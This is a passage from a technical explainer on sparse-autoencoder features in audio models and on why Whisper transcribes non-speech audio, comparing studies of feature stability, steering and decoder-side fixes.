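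The researchers conclude that the networks recognise a sound from a combination of basic acoustic properties, such as loudness and pitch. In AST, removing neurons with basic descriptions like "high-pitched" and "loud" did more harm than removing neurons with abstract descriptions like "dramatic". Removing the neurons for just one basic property had much less effect than removing the whole basic group. The evidence is modest, because removing the whole group was only slightly more harmful than removing random neurons.

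In the study, 2,800 neurons had the dog label, but this doesn't show that a network needs that many to represent a dog, because the researchers did not look for the smallest sufficient set. They suggest that the frozen BEATs may have been so robust because it has backup neurons, which compensate when others are lost. Poor labels could also explain it, since the labelling method was least accurate on that network's output neurons.

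Training may affect how mixed the neurons are. The share of neurons without a clear common theme fell in deeper layers of AST, which learned from sound labels, but stayed about the same at every depth in the frozen BEATs, which had learned without labels. Whisper also learned from labels, but these were text and few of them named sounds, so we can't use this result to predict how its neurons behave.

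### Would a second dictionary find the same features?

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights. If two autoencoders trained on the same activations learn different features, at least some of those features depend on the starting weights as well as on the speech encoder. Aparin and colleagues tested this with the rule they used to compare HuBERT with Whisper, which counts two features as a match if they are active together in more than half of the frames in which either is active.

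The rule is fairly strict. If two features each fire in 300 frames and share 200 of them, the overlap is 200/400, or exactly 0.5, and they do not match.

The table gives the number of matched features out of 6,144. The "half-trained and final" rows compare a finished dictionary with a version saved halfway through training.

| Dictionaries compared | Test audio | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
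|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, two random starts | LibriSpeech | 419 | 1,768 | 2,930 | 4,295 | 3,164 |
| HuBERT, two random starts | Music | 363 | 1,517 | 2,537 | 3,390 | 2,267 |
| HuBERT, two random starts | FSD50K | 447 | 1,395 | 2,292 | 2,725 | 1,826 |
| HuBERT, half-trained and final | FSD50K | 1,544 | 2,220 | 2,956 | 3,314 | 2,919 |
| Whisper, half-trained and final | FSD50K | 1,354 | 1,931 | 1,550 | 2,816 | 2,606 |
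| HuBERT and Whisper | FSD50K | 25 | 25 | 12 | 11 | 13 |

*AudioSAE* reports in its abstract that over 50% of features are consistent across random starts. On LibriSpeech, the share exceeds 50% at layers 10 and 12 but not at layers 1, 4 and 7. At layer 12, it falls from 51% on LibriSpeech to 30% on FSD50K, the collection most relevant to non-speech sounds. All these figures are for HuBERT, and the tables include no such comparison for Whisper.

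Inactive features probably explain part of the drop. The match rate is always calculated over all 6,144 features, but a feature for a vowel may never fire on recordings of rain and machinery, and without firing it cannot match anything. The FSD50K sample was also small, with 74,700 frames (about 25 minutes) against 749,450 for LibriSpeech (just over four hours). If only 3,000 features had fired on FSD50K, for example, the 1,826 matches would be 61% of the active features. Counting only active features would give a fairer measure of stability.

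Inactive features cannot explain the difference between HuBERT and Whisper. At layer 12, at least 1,826 of HuBERT's features must have been active on FSD50K, because they matched features from another random start, but only 13 had a match in Whisper. Small timing differences may explain some of the gap. If two features each fire for three frames and one starts a frame later, they overlap in only two of four frames and miss the cutoff. Comparing activations over a slightly wider window would show how many matches this rule misses.

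Aparin and colleagues do not report whether the features for laughter or sneezing were among the stable ones.

### The same region, divided differently

Researchers have studied this problem in more detail in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starts, and only 30% of the features were shared. L1 autoencoders were more stable than Top-k ones, even at the same sparsity. The best-known dictionaries for Whisper belong to the Top-k family, including those in *AudioSAE* and the one in which Sadov found a laughter feature. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

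Unstable features may still reflect consistent structure in a model's activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-k autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the random start. Most features had a close counterpart in nearly every run, but a smaller group had one in almost none. These unstable features fired less often and contributed much less to the reconstruction, but together their directions occupied a region of activation space that was largely the same from run to run.

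For example, the vectors for laughs and coughs might vary within one plane. One dictionary could have one direction for laughs and another for coughs. A second dictionary could instead have one direction for any burst of breath and another for whether the voice is sounding. Both could rebuild the vectors well, but only the first would contain a laughter feature. Sadov's feature for coughing, laughter and sneezing may similarly depend on which dictionary was used.

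If audio dictionaries behave like those for GPT-2, features for rare sounds are the most likely to change between runs. A single feature for sneezing would then be less trustworthy than one for a common vowel, but this is an extrapolation from a text model.

Training may contribute little to the interpretability of a sparse autoencoder's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones, which did nearly as well on interpretability, probing with few features and causal editing. On artificial data with known features, trained autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features, although they explained 71% of the variance.

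Aparin and colleagues found that their highest-ranked features did better than randomly chosen ones, but both sets came from the same trained dictionary. Repeating the search for laughter with a partly random dictionary would show how often a feature passes the F1 cutoff even though its direction wasn't learned from Whisper.

### Features with holes

A laughter feature can also fail to activate on some kinds of laughter because another feature activates on them instead. This is called feature absorption, and Sadov lists it among the limitations of sparse autoencoders.

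A general feature can miss some examples of its sound because training favors using few features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for laughter and another for children's voices. A laughing child activates both. If the dictionary instead learns a feature for children's laughter, whose direction combines the two, it can reconstruct the same frame with one active feature. The general laughter feature then does not activate when a child laughs.

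If a dictionary has one feature for children's laughter and a general laughter feature that misses it, this split would distort the search for features that match a label. If 12 of 40 laughter recordings are of children, the general feature can find at most 28 of them, so its recall is limited to 70% even if it never makes a false detection. Deleting the general feature would not erase laughter, because the children's feature would remain. A sound can therefore look distributed partly because of how the dictionary splits it up.

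Training on more data may not reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language-model activations with between 5 million and 500 million examples. Those trained on fewer examples often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million. No comparable measurement exists for the Whisper dictionaries.

### Features that never fire

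Dead features, which never become active, make percentages hard to interpret. When Aparin and colleagues tried larger dictionaries, the number of active features grew, but their share of the dictionary fell. A dead feature contains no information about any sound, so it comes last in the ranking. If only 4,000 of the 6,144 features were alive, deleting the top 1,152 would remove 19% of the full dictionary but 29% of the live features.

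Dead features can also be a sign that an encoder is a poor fit for the method. Aparin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the audio codec EnCodec and found about as many live features as there were dimensions in the original vectors. They dropped EnCodec from the study because the larger dictionary gave no sparser description.

### How much and which audio?

An autoencoder can produce good reconstructions before its features have settled. For one autoencoder on the language model Gemma 2, Ghosh and colleagues found that training on 5 million examples gave reconstructions close to those of a version trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features strictly matched that version's. With 50 million examples, 29% matched.

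Each *AudioSAE* dictionary was trained on 500 million frames, about 75 million of which came from non-speech sounds other than music. Neighbouring frames overlap, so there were far fewer distinct examples than frames. The dictionaries may have had too little data on rare sounds to learn reproducible features for them, even if they reconstruct those sounds well.

The choice of examples also affects the result. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that favours examples unlike those already chosen. Random selection gave better reconstructions, but in 79% of comparisons the more varied selection gave features that a language model could describe more accurately. Aparin and colleagues gave extra weight to small collections of non-speech sounds, which may have produced clearer features for sneezes and alarms than Whisper's usual speech data would have.

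So the number of features per sound also depends partly on the mix of training audio. A dictionary trained on a lot of traffic noise may have separate features for engines, horns and tyres, while one trained mainly on speech may represent all three with a single noise feature. Sadov's dictionaries differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the audio. Isolating it would require training otherwise identical dictionaries on the same Whisper layer with different audio mixtures.

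## Do these features affect what the recogniser writes?

Changing a small set of dictionary features in Whisper's encoder makes the decoder much less likely to treat non-speech audio as speech, so some of what the encoder represents about such audio affects the decoder's output. However, researchers chose those features because they predict hallucinations, and nobody has shown that they are the ones that represent music, noise or silence. Other researchers have reduced hallucinations about as much by changing only the decoder.

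All this evidence comes from recordings in which nobody speaks. The correct transcript is then empty, so any text is an error.

### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński et al., 2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files, mostly from AudioSet, after removing those whose labels suggested speech, singing or music. The model produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of these hallucinations. Another common one credited the subtitles to an online community, which suggests Whisper learned such phrases from video subtitles.

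Most of this text has little to do with the sound. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) found that large-v3 transcribed 55.2% of the clips in UrbanSound8K as "so", even though the dataset contains ten kinds of city sound. Barański and colleagues also cut or repeated 200 recordings to give them different lengths. The recogniser produced text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. Only 18% to 31% of these hallucinations matched the text it had produced for the original recording.

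Some hallucinations fit the sound. "Meow" is among the 15 most common outputs in Barański and colleagues' list, and animal recordings often produced words such as "bark" or "woof". In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) report that a barking dog in FSD50K produced "dog, dog, dog, dog". The decoder evidently used information about the sound here. These outputs still count as hallucinations, although they are closer to subtitle notes than to invented sentences.

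Hallucinations also occur in recordings that contain speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the results with one second of added sound and in 44.5% with 30 seconds. The longer recordings did not fit into one 30-second segment, which may explain part of the increase. In a separate test, using a voice activity detector to remove the non-speech parts before transcription reduced the hallucination rate from 21.3% to 0.2%.

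### How text gets past the filter

Whisper's filter discards text only when the no-speech probability p is high and the average log-probability l is low:

p > 0.6 and l < −1

This rule presumably protects faint speech that the decoder can transcribe confidently even though the no-speech probability is high. But Aparin and colleagues report that hallucinated text often has a high average log-probability and a low no-speech probability, so it can pass both checks.

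Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala point out that the decoder computes both numbers. The filter is therefore not an independent check on the decoder, and whatever leads the decoder to produce text for a jackhammer may also lower the no-speech probability. Some software doesn't apply the filter at all. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) gives the example of vLLM, a popular system for running models, which has no setting for either threshold.

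### Why the reported rates differ so much

The two studies that steer dictionary features define hallucination by these scores, without reading the transcripts. *AudioSAE* counts a non-speech clip as a hallucination if p is below 0.5. In the follow-up study, Aparin and colleagues count every clip that Whisper's filter would keep, which is any clip with p below 0.6 or l above −1. Four invented clips show the difference.

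| No-speech probability | Average log-probability | Whisper's filter | Counted in *AudioSAE* | Counted in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −1.4 | Discards the text | No | No |
| 0.90 | −0.4 | Keeps the text | No | Yes |
| 0.55 | −1.4 | Keeps the text | No | Yes |
| 0.20 | −0.4 | Keeps the text | Yes | Yes |

The broader definition gives much higher rates for the same model. For unmodified Whisper small, the rate on MUSAN noise is 33% in *AudioSAE* and 79.2% in the follow-up. The rates are 26% and 80.2% on FSD50K without speech-related clips, and 51% and 68.9% on WHAM!. The two studies did not always use the same parts of each collection, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

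Other studies count the text itself. The next table compares three measures on UrbanSound8K.

| What counts as a hallucination | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any text at all | Not reported | 99.97% |
| Any clip that Whisper's filter would keep | 67.09% | 95.98% |
| Text that remains after a filter based on no-speech probability | 12.33% | 76.08% |

The first row comes from Wang and colleagues, the second from the follow-up by Aparin and colleagues, and the third from Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala. The procedure published in the third study rejects a clip whenever p exceeds 0.6, regardless of the decoder's confidence. If the studies otherwise ran Whisper small in the same way, about 55 of the 67 percentage points in the second row come from clips where the decoder gave a high no-speech probability and also had high confidence in its text.

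Even counting how often a model produces any text can exaggerate the problem. Zolkepli found that large-v3 produced some output for all 42 clips of room tone in one test, but only 61.9% of the outputs contained words. Some of the others may have been just a full stop. The share with words was 97.0% for music and 89.9% for other sounds, though some of the music may have included singing.

### Steering 100 features

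To find features to steer, Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier on Whisper small's dictionary features. Its task was to predict which non-speech clips would have a no-speech probability below 0.5. They selected the 100 features with the largest weights, positive or negative. While Whisper ran, they replaced each frame's vector with one rebuilt from the changed activations:

x′ = W_dec (f(x) + αs) + b_dec

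Here s is −1 for a selected feature that predicts hallucination, +1 for one that predicts its absence, and 0 for every other feature, and α sets the steering strength. The dictionary's imperfect reconstruction changes the vector slightly even without steering, so the table includes a version with only the dictionary inserted.

| Test | Unmodified | Dictionary inserted, no steering | 100 features, α = 1 | 100 features, α = 3 |
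|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSAN, false detections of speech | 33% | 31% | 12% | 0% |
| FSD50K, false detections of speech | 26% | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| WHAM!, false detections of speech | 51% | 36% | 14% | 3% |
| LibriSpeech, word error rate | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

*AudioSAE* reports an average reduction of 70% from the unmodified model. On WHAM!, however, 15 points of the 37-point reduction come from inserting the dictionary, before any feature is changed. Aparin and colleagues say this needs further study. Perhaps the reconstruction loses some detail of the background noise that the decoder would otherwise mistake for speech. Steering lowers the rate by about 60% on all three collections when the baseline is the model with the dictionary inserted but no features changed.

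At α = 3, steering almost eliminates both false detections and Whisper's ability to transcribe. A normal frame has about 50 active features. Steering shifts twice that many, by the same amount in every frame, whether or not they were active. Shifting fewer features damages transcription less. When Aparin and colleagues shifted only the top ten at α = 3, the word error rate was 5.4%, and the false detection rates fell to 19%, 14% and 24%.

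A direction found without a dictionary also works, though less well. Aparin and colleagues subtracted the average activations of one group of MUSAN clips from those of the other and steered along the difference. This lowered the rates to 20%, 15% and 32%. (The paper is inconsistent about where the steering took place. The main results describe a dictionary in the last layer, while the appendix refers to the eighth block.)

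### Predicting which clips will pass the filter

In the follow-up study, Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier for each encoder layer of Whisper small and large-v3 to predict whether Whisper's filter would keep a non-speech clip. The classifier used each feature's average over the frames where it was active. Prediction was best in the last layers. Accuracy stopped improving at about 50 to 100 features, and the top 10 to 25 gave most of it.

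With the settings in this study, the decoder always gives the same output for the same encoder vectors, so those vectors fully determine whether a clip passes the filter. Some success in predicting the outcome was therefore inevitable, but it is informative that a weighted sum of a few averaged features predicts it fairly well.

Aparin and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over the layers, dictionary features reached 0.74 for Whisper small and 0.80 for large-v3 on the full test set. The encoder's original vectors reached 0.76 and 0.77, so the dictionary features did not consistently predict better.

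Part of this score may come from recognising the type of recording. Large-v3's hallucination rate was 95% on UrbanSound8K, 92% on WHAM! and 75% on FSD50K. Ranking clips only by the rate for their collection would give an AUC of about 0.70. That can't be the whole explanation, because the AUC for large-v3 was also between 0.72 and 0.87 within each collection.

The predictive features also depend on the training recordings. When the classifier for Whisper small was trained only on the 930 MUSAN noise clips, its AUC on WHAM! was 0.49, no better than guessing. A feature that predicted hallucination for every kind of sound should have worked on WHAM! too. The small number of MUSAN clips may explain some of the failure, but the result is consistent with a classifier that learned which MUSAN sounds cause hallucinations.

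### Fewer features, and a high cost in Chinese

In the follow-up, Aparin and colleagues steered with 25 features in Whisper small and ten per layer in large-v3. They moved each feature by a multiple of its average activation, rather than moving them all by the same amount. The multiple was 3 for Whisper small, 5 for a single layer of large-v3 and 3.5 for two layers together. The table shows the effects on non-speech clips, English speech and Chinese speech. Character error rate is like word error rate, but measures errors in characters instead of words.

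| Model and steered features | Non-speech clips kept | English word error rate (LibriSpeech clean) | Chinese character error rate (FLEURS) | Chinese character error rate (AISHELL-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 72.63% | 3.50% | 21.96% | 26.98% |
| Small, 25 in layer 12 | 14.11% | 4.45% | 79.01% | 92.98% |
| Small, 25 in layer 1 | 0.89% | 123.95% | 750.76% | 127.91% |
| Large-v3, none | 86.88% | 2.11% | 9.29% | 10.54% |
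| Large-v3, 10 in layer 32 | 29.03% | 2.38% | 42.87% | 39.27% |
| Large-v3, 10 in each of layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 59.92% | 66.24% |

Steering layer 1 of Whisper small gave the best result on non-speech clips, but its word error rate shows that transcription collapsed. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.) Aparin and colleagues chose the steering strength for the last layer and applied it unchanged to the others, so a gentler change to layer 1 might have done less harm.

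Steering in the last layers had a fairly small effect on English transcripts but made Chinese ones almost useless. Aparin and colleagues attribute part of the damage to the dictionaries, which had not been trained on Chinese. Inserting a dictionary without steering raised large-v3's error rate on the Chinese part of FLEURS from 9.29% to an average of 19.09% across layers, which leaves much of the damage unexplained. Steering Whisper small along a plain direction in its last layer, without a dictionary, also raised the rate, from 21.96% to 32.25%. The steered directions seem to overlap with ones the decoder needs for Chinese speech.

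### Does steering show that the decoder uses these features?

These changes were far from normal, so they do not show that the decoder relies on the features at their usual strength. Suppose a feature that predicts hallucination has an average activation of 0.4, and its activation in the current frame is 0.3. With a multiple of 3, the steered value is

0.3 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.9

Dictionary features normally have activations of zero or more, so a negative value produces a vector unlike those the decoder usually receives.

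Aparin and colleagues also tried a gentler method that multiplied or divided active features by 1.5 and left inactive ones at zero. When they steered only a few features in Whisper small, adding a fixed amount reduced hallucinations more than this scaling did. They suggest that hallucinations may depend partly on features that are wrongly inactive. If so, some of the improvement came from switching features on, and we can't conclude that the steered features had been causing the hallucinations.

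A better test of whether the recogniser normally uses the selected features would be to set them to zero in clips where they are active, and compare the effect with that of zeroing equally active features chosen at random. Neither steering study reports such a test.

Both studies also measure success by the decoder's scores. A lower hallucination rate could mean that Whisper stops inventing text, or that it invents the same text with a higher no-speech probability and the filter then removes it. Users would see an empty transcript in either case, but only the first would show that the features affect the words Whisper generates.

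### Are the steered features the noise features?

Neither study identifies what the steered features respond to. Aparin and colleagues chose theirs by their weights in a classifier and did not publish labels for them, such as "music", "broadband noise" or "silence before speech".

The features behind these results cannot be the ones that matched "laughter" or "sighing and sneezing" in the *AudioSAE* label search. In Whisper small, those matches were in the separate dictionaries for layers 1 to 7 and 9, whereas the follow-up's main result comes from layer 12 and *AudioSAE* steered features in layer 8 or 12. Related features could exist in these layers, but none passed the search's cutoff.

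The classifier's weights also do not show what a feature means. A feature for traffic could get a large weight because Whisper often hallucinates on traffic recordings, even if the decoder does not use the feature. A feature for vowels could get a large weight because some noises resemble vowels. The damage to Chinese fits the idea that at least some of the features help to represent speech.

Researchers could check this without new training, because the dictionaries are public and the analysis of speech, music and environmental sounds already covers every layer of Whisper small. They could look up how often each of the 25 features fires in each domain and listen to the clips that activate it most. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

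### Changing only the decoder

Wang and colleagues reduced hallucinations without changing the encoder. Large-v3's decoder has 32 layers, each with 20 self-attention heads, which let the decoder use the tokens it has already produced. They switched off one head number at a time and measured the share of UrbanSound8K clips for which the model produced any text.

| Change to the decoder | Clips with any text | Word error rate, LibriSpeech clean | Word error rate, LibriSpeech other |
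|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 switched off | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 trained further | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder trained further | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues describe this as three heads causing over 75% of the hallucinations, but each head number refers to one head in every layer, so the three numbers cover 96 of the 640 self-attention heads. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 1 in one layer has no connection to head 1 in the next, and the responsible heads may be a small part of each group. The groups' effects also don't simply add together, since switching off head 0 as well made the result worse.

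Wang and colleagues further trained only the three groups of heads, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. The encoder therefore produced the same vectors for each clip as before. Those vectors must already have contained enough information for the decoder to reject most UrbanSound8K clips while still transcribing LibriSpeech.

The follow-up by Aparin and colleagues lists the 24.10% and 15.51% beside its own best result for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, 19.88%. These figures are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues count any text, while Aparin and colleagues count clips that would pass the filter.

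### Removing one direction inside the decoder

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala worked on the decoder's vectors instead of its heads. They collected these vectors for ESC-50 clips that produced hallucinations and for clips that Whisper correctly left empty. They then subtracted vectors of one kind from vectors of the other and found the directions in which the differences were largest. For Whisper small, they used a single direction b, with length 1, at decoder layer 10. During transcription, they removed whatever part of the decoder's vector h lay along it:

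h′ = h − (h · b) b

For example, if h is (3, 4) and b is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). This removes only what is already there, so it is better evidence that the recogniser normally uses the direction than adding several times a feature's average activation would be. On ESC-50 clips not used to find the direction, the rate fell from 23.50% to 1.50%, while the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech rose from 4.04% to 4.51%. Removing the same direction reduced the rate on UrbanSound8K from 12.33% to 0.81%.

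In Whisper large-v3, removing four directions lowered the hallucination rate on ESC-50 from 44.25% to 1.50%, but the model then rejected 10.50% of clean LibriSpeech recordings as non-speech. To limit this, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala removed the directions only when the original no-speech probability was at least 0.05. With this threshold, Whisper rejected 2.86% of the speech recordings, and the hallucination rate was 8.38%.

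The change works largely by raising the no-speech probability, so the filter removes more text. The directions may therefore influence a general decision about whether to accept a segment, whether it contains speech or noise. The subtraction also compares different recordings, so the directions could include ordinary differences between sounds. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala did not trace the directions to particular features in the encoder.

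### Quiet models can lose real speech

LibriSpeech may not reveal all the harm from these changes, because people reading audiobooks rarely say the phrases that Whisper often hallucinates, such as "thanks for watching". Zolkepli tested this with 6,267 synthetic recordings of such phrases. A version of Whisper that others had trained further on Malaysian speech and non-speech audio produced words for 9.3% of non-speech clips, compared with 89.9% for the original large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of the recorded phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

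Zolkepli then trained large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs, with spoken examples of such phrases in one run of each pair and not in the other. In the runs without these examples that preserved accuracy on LibriSpeech, phrase recovery fell to between 51.1% and 60.2%. The best run with the examples recovered 82.7% of the phrases and reduced the rate of words written on room tone from 61.9% to 2.4%. Wang and colleagues trained only on non-speech audio and tested speech recognition only on LibriSpeech, so their model could have a similar weakness. Steering could too, since neither steering study tested such phrases.

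### Does the decoder ignore the encoder?

In *Where Do AED Hallucinations Come From?*, Zulawski considers whether hallucinations occur because the encoder doesn't distinguish speech from non-speech or because the decoder doesn't use the distinction. A probe of the encoder in Zulawski's recogniser separated speech from non-speech almost perfectly, which favours the second explanation. Zulawski had earlier reduced hallucinations by training on more non-speech audio, and suggests that this taught the decoder to use a distinction the encoder already made.

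The *Calm-Whisper* results support this idea in Whisper, because improving the decoder helped even though the encoder was unchanged. Wang and colleagues also tested Conformer-CTC, a recogniser that has no decoder generating text token by token. It produced text for only 13.52% of UrbanSound8K clips. This result is consistent with the idea, although Conformer-CTC's training data also differed from Whisper's.

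The decoder seems to receive this information but not to act on it reliably, so "ignores" is too strong. Steering the encoder changes the no-speech probability and meowing produces "meow", which would not happen if the decoder made no use of the information. Zulawski's own later experiment, which moved the encoder's vectors further from speech, stopped about half of the hallucinations. Glazer and colleagues' probe also found the distinction inside Whisper's decoder, though the probe may have relied on the text already produced.

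Correcting an error by changing Whisper's encoder output or its decoder does not show which part caused the error. The decoder writes the transcript from the encoder's output. Steering changes that output, and *Calm-Whisper* changes the decoder. Either can turn a false "thank you" into an empty transcript, even if the original error came from how the encoder and decoder work together.

Glazer and colleagues also skipped the last layers of large-v3's encoder and passed the output of an earlier layer straight to the decoder. With layers up to about 22, the transcript was mostly empty or just punctuation, so poor input alone does not make the decoder invent sentences. With some layers between 20 and 27, the transcript sometimes began like the real sentence and continued with fluent but unrelated text. One recording that began "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." In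 these examples, the input resembled speech enough for the decoder to start a sentence but was not clear enough for it to finish correctly.

Repetition loops, in which Whisper writes the same words over and over, depend on cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the encoder's vectors. Glazer and colleagues studied 102 speech recordings that tended to cause loops. They replaced the output of individual decoder components with the output from a recording that caused no loop. Replacing the cross-attention output in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, while replacing the output of self-attention or the feed-forward layers had no measurable effect. *Calm-Whisper* reduced hallucinations on non-speech audio by changing self-attention, so those hallucinations and the loops may have different causes.
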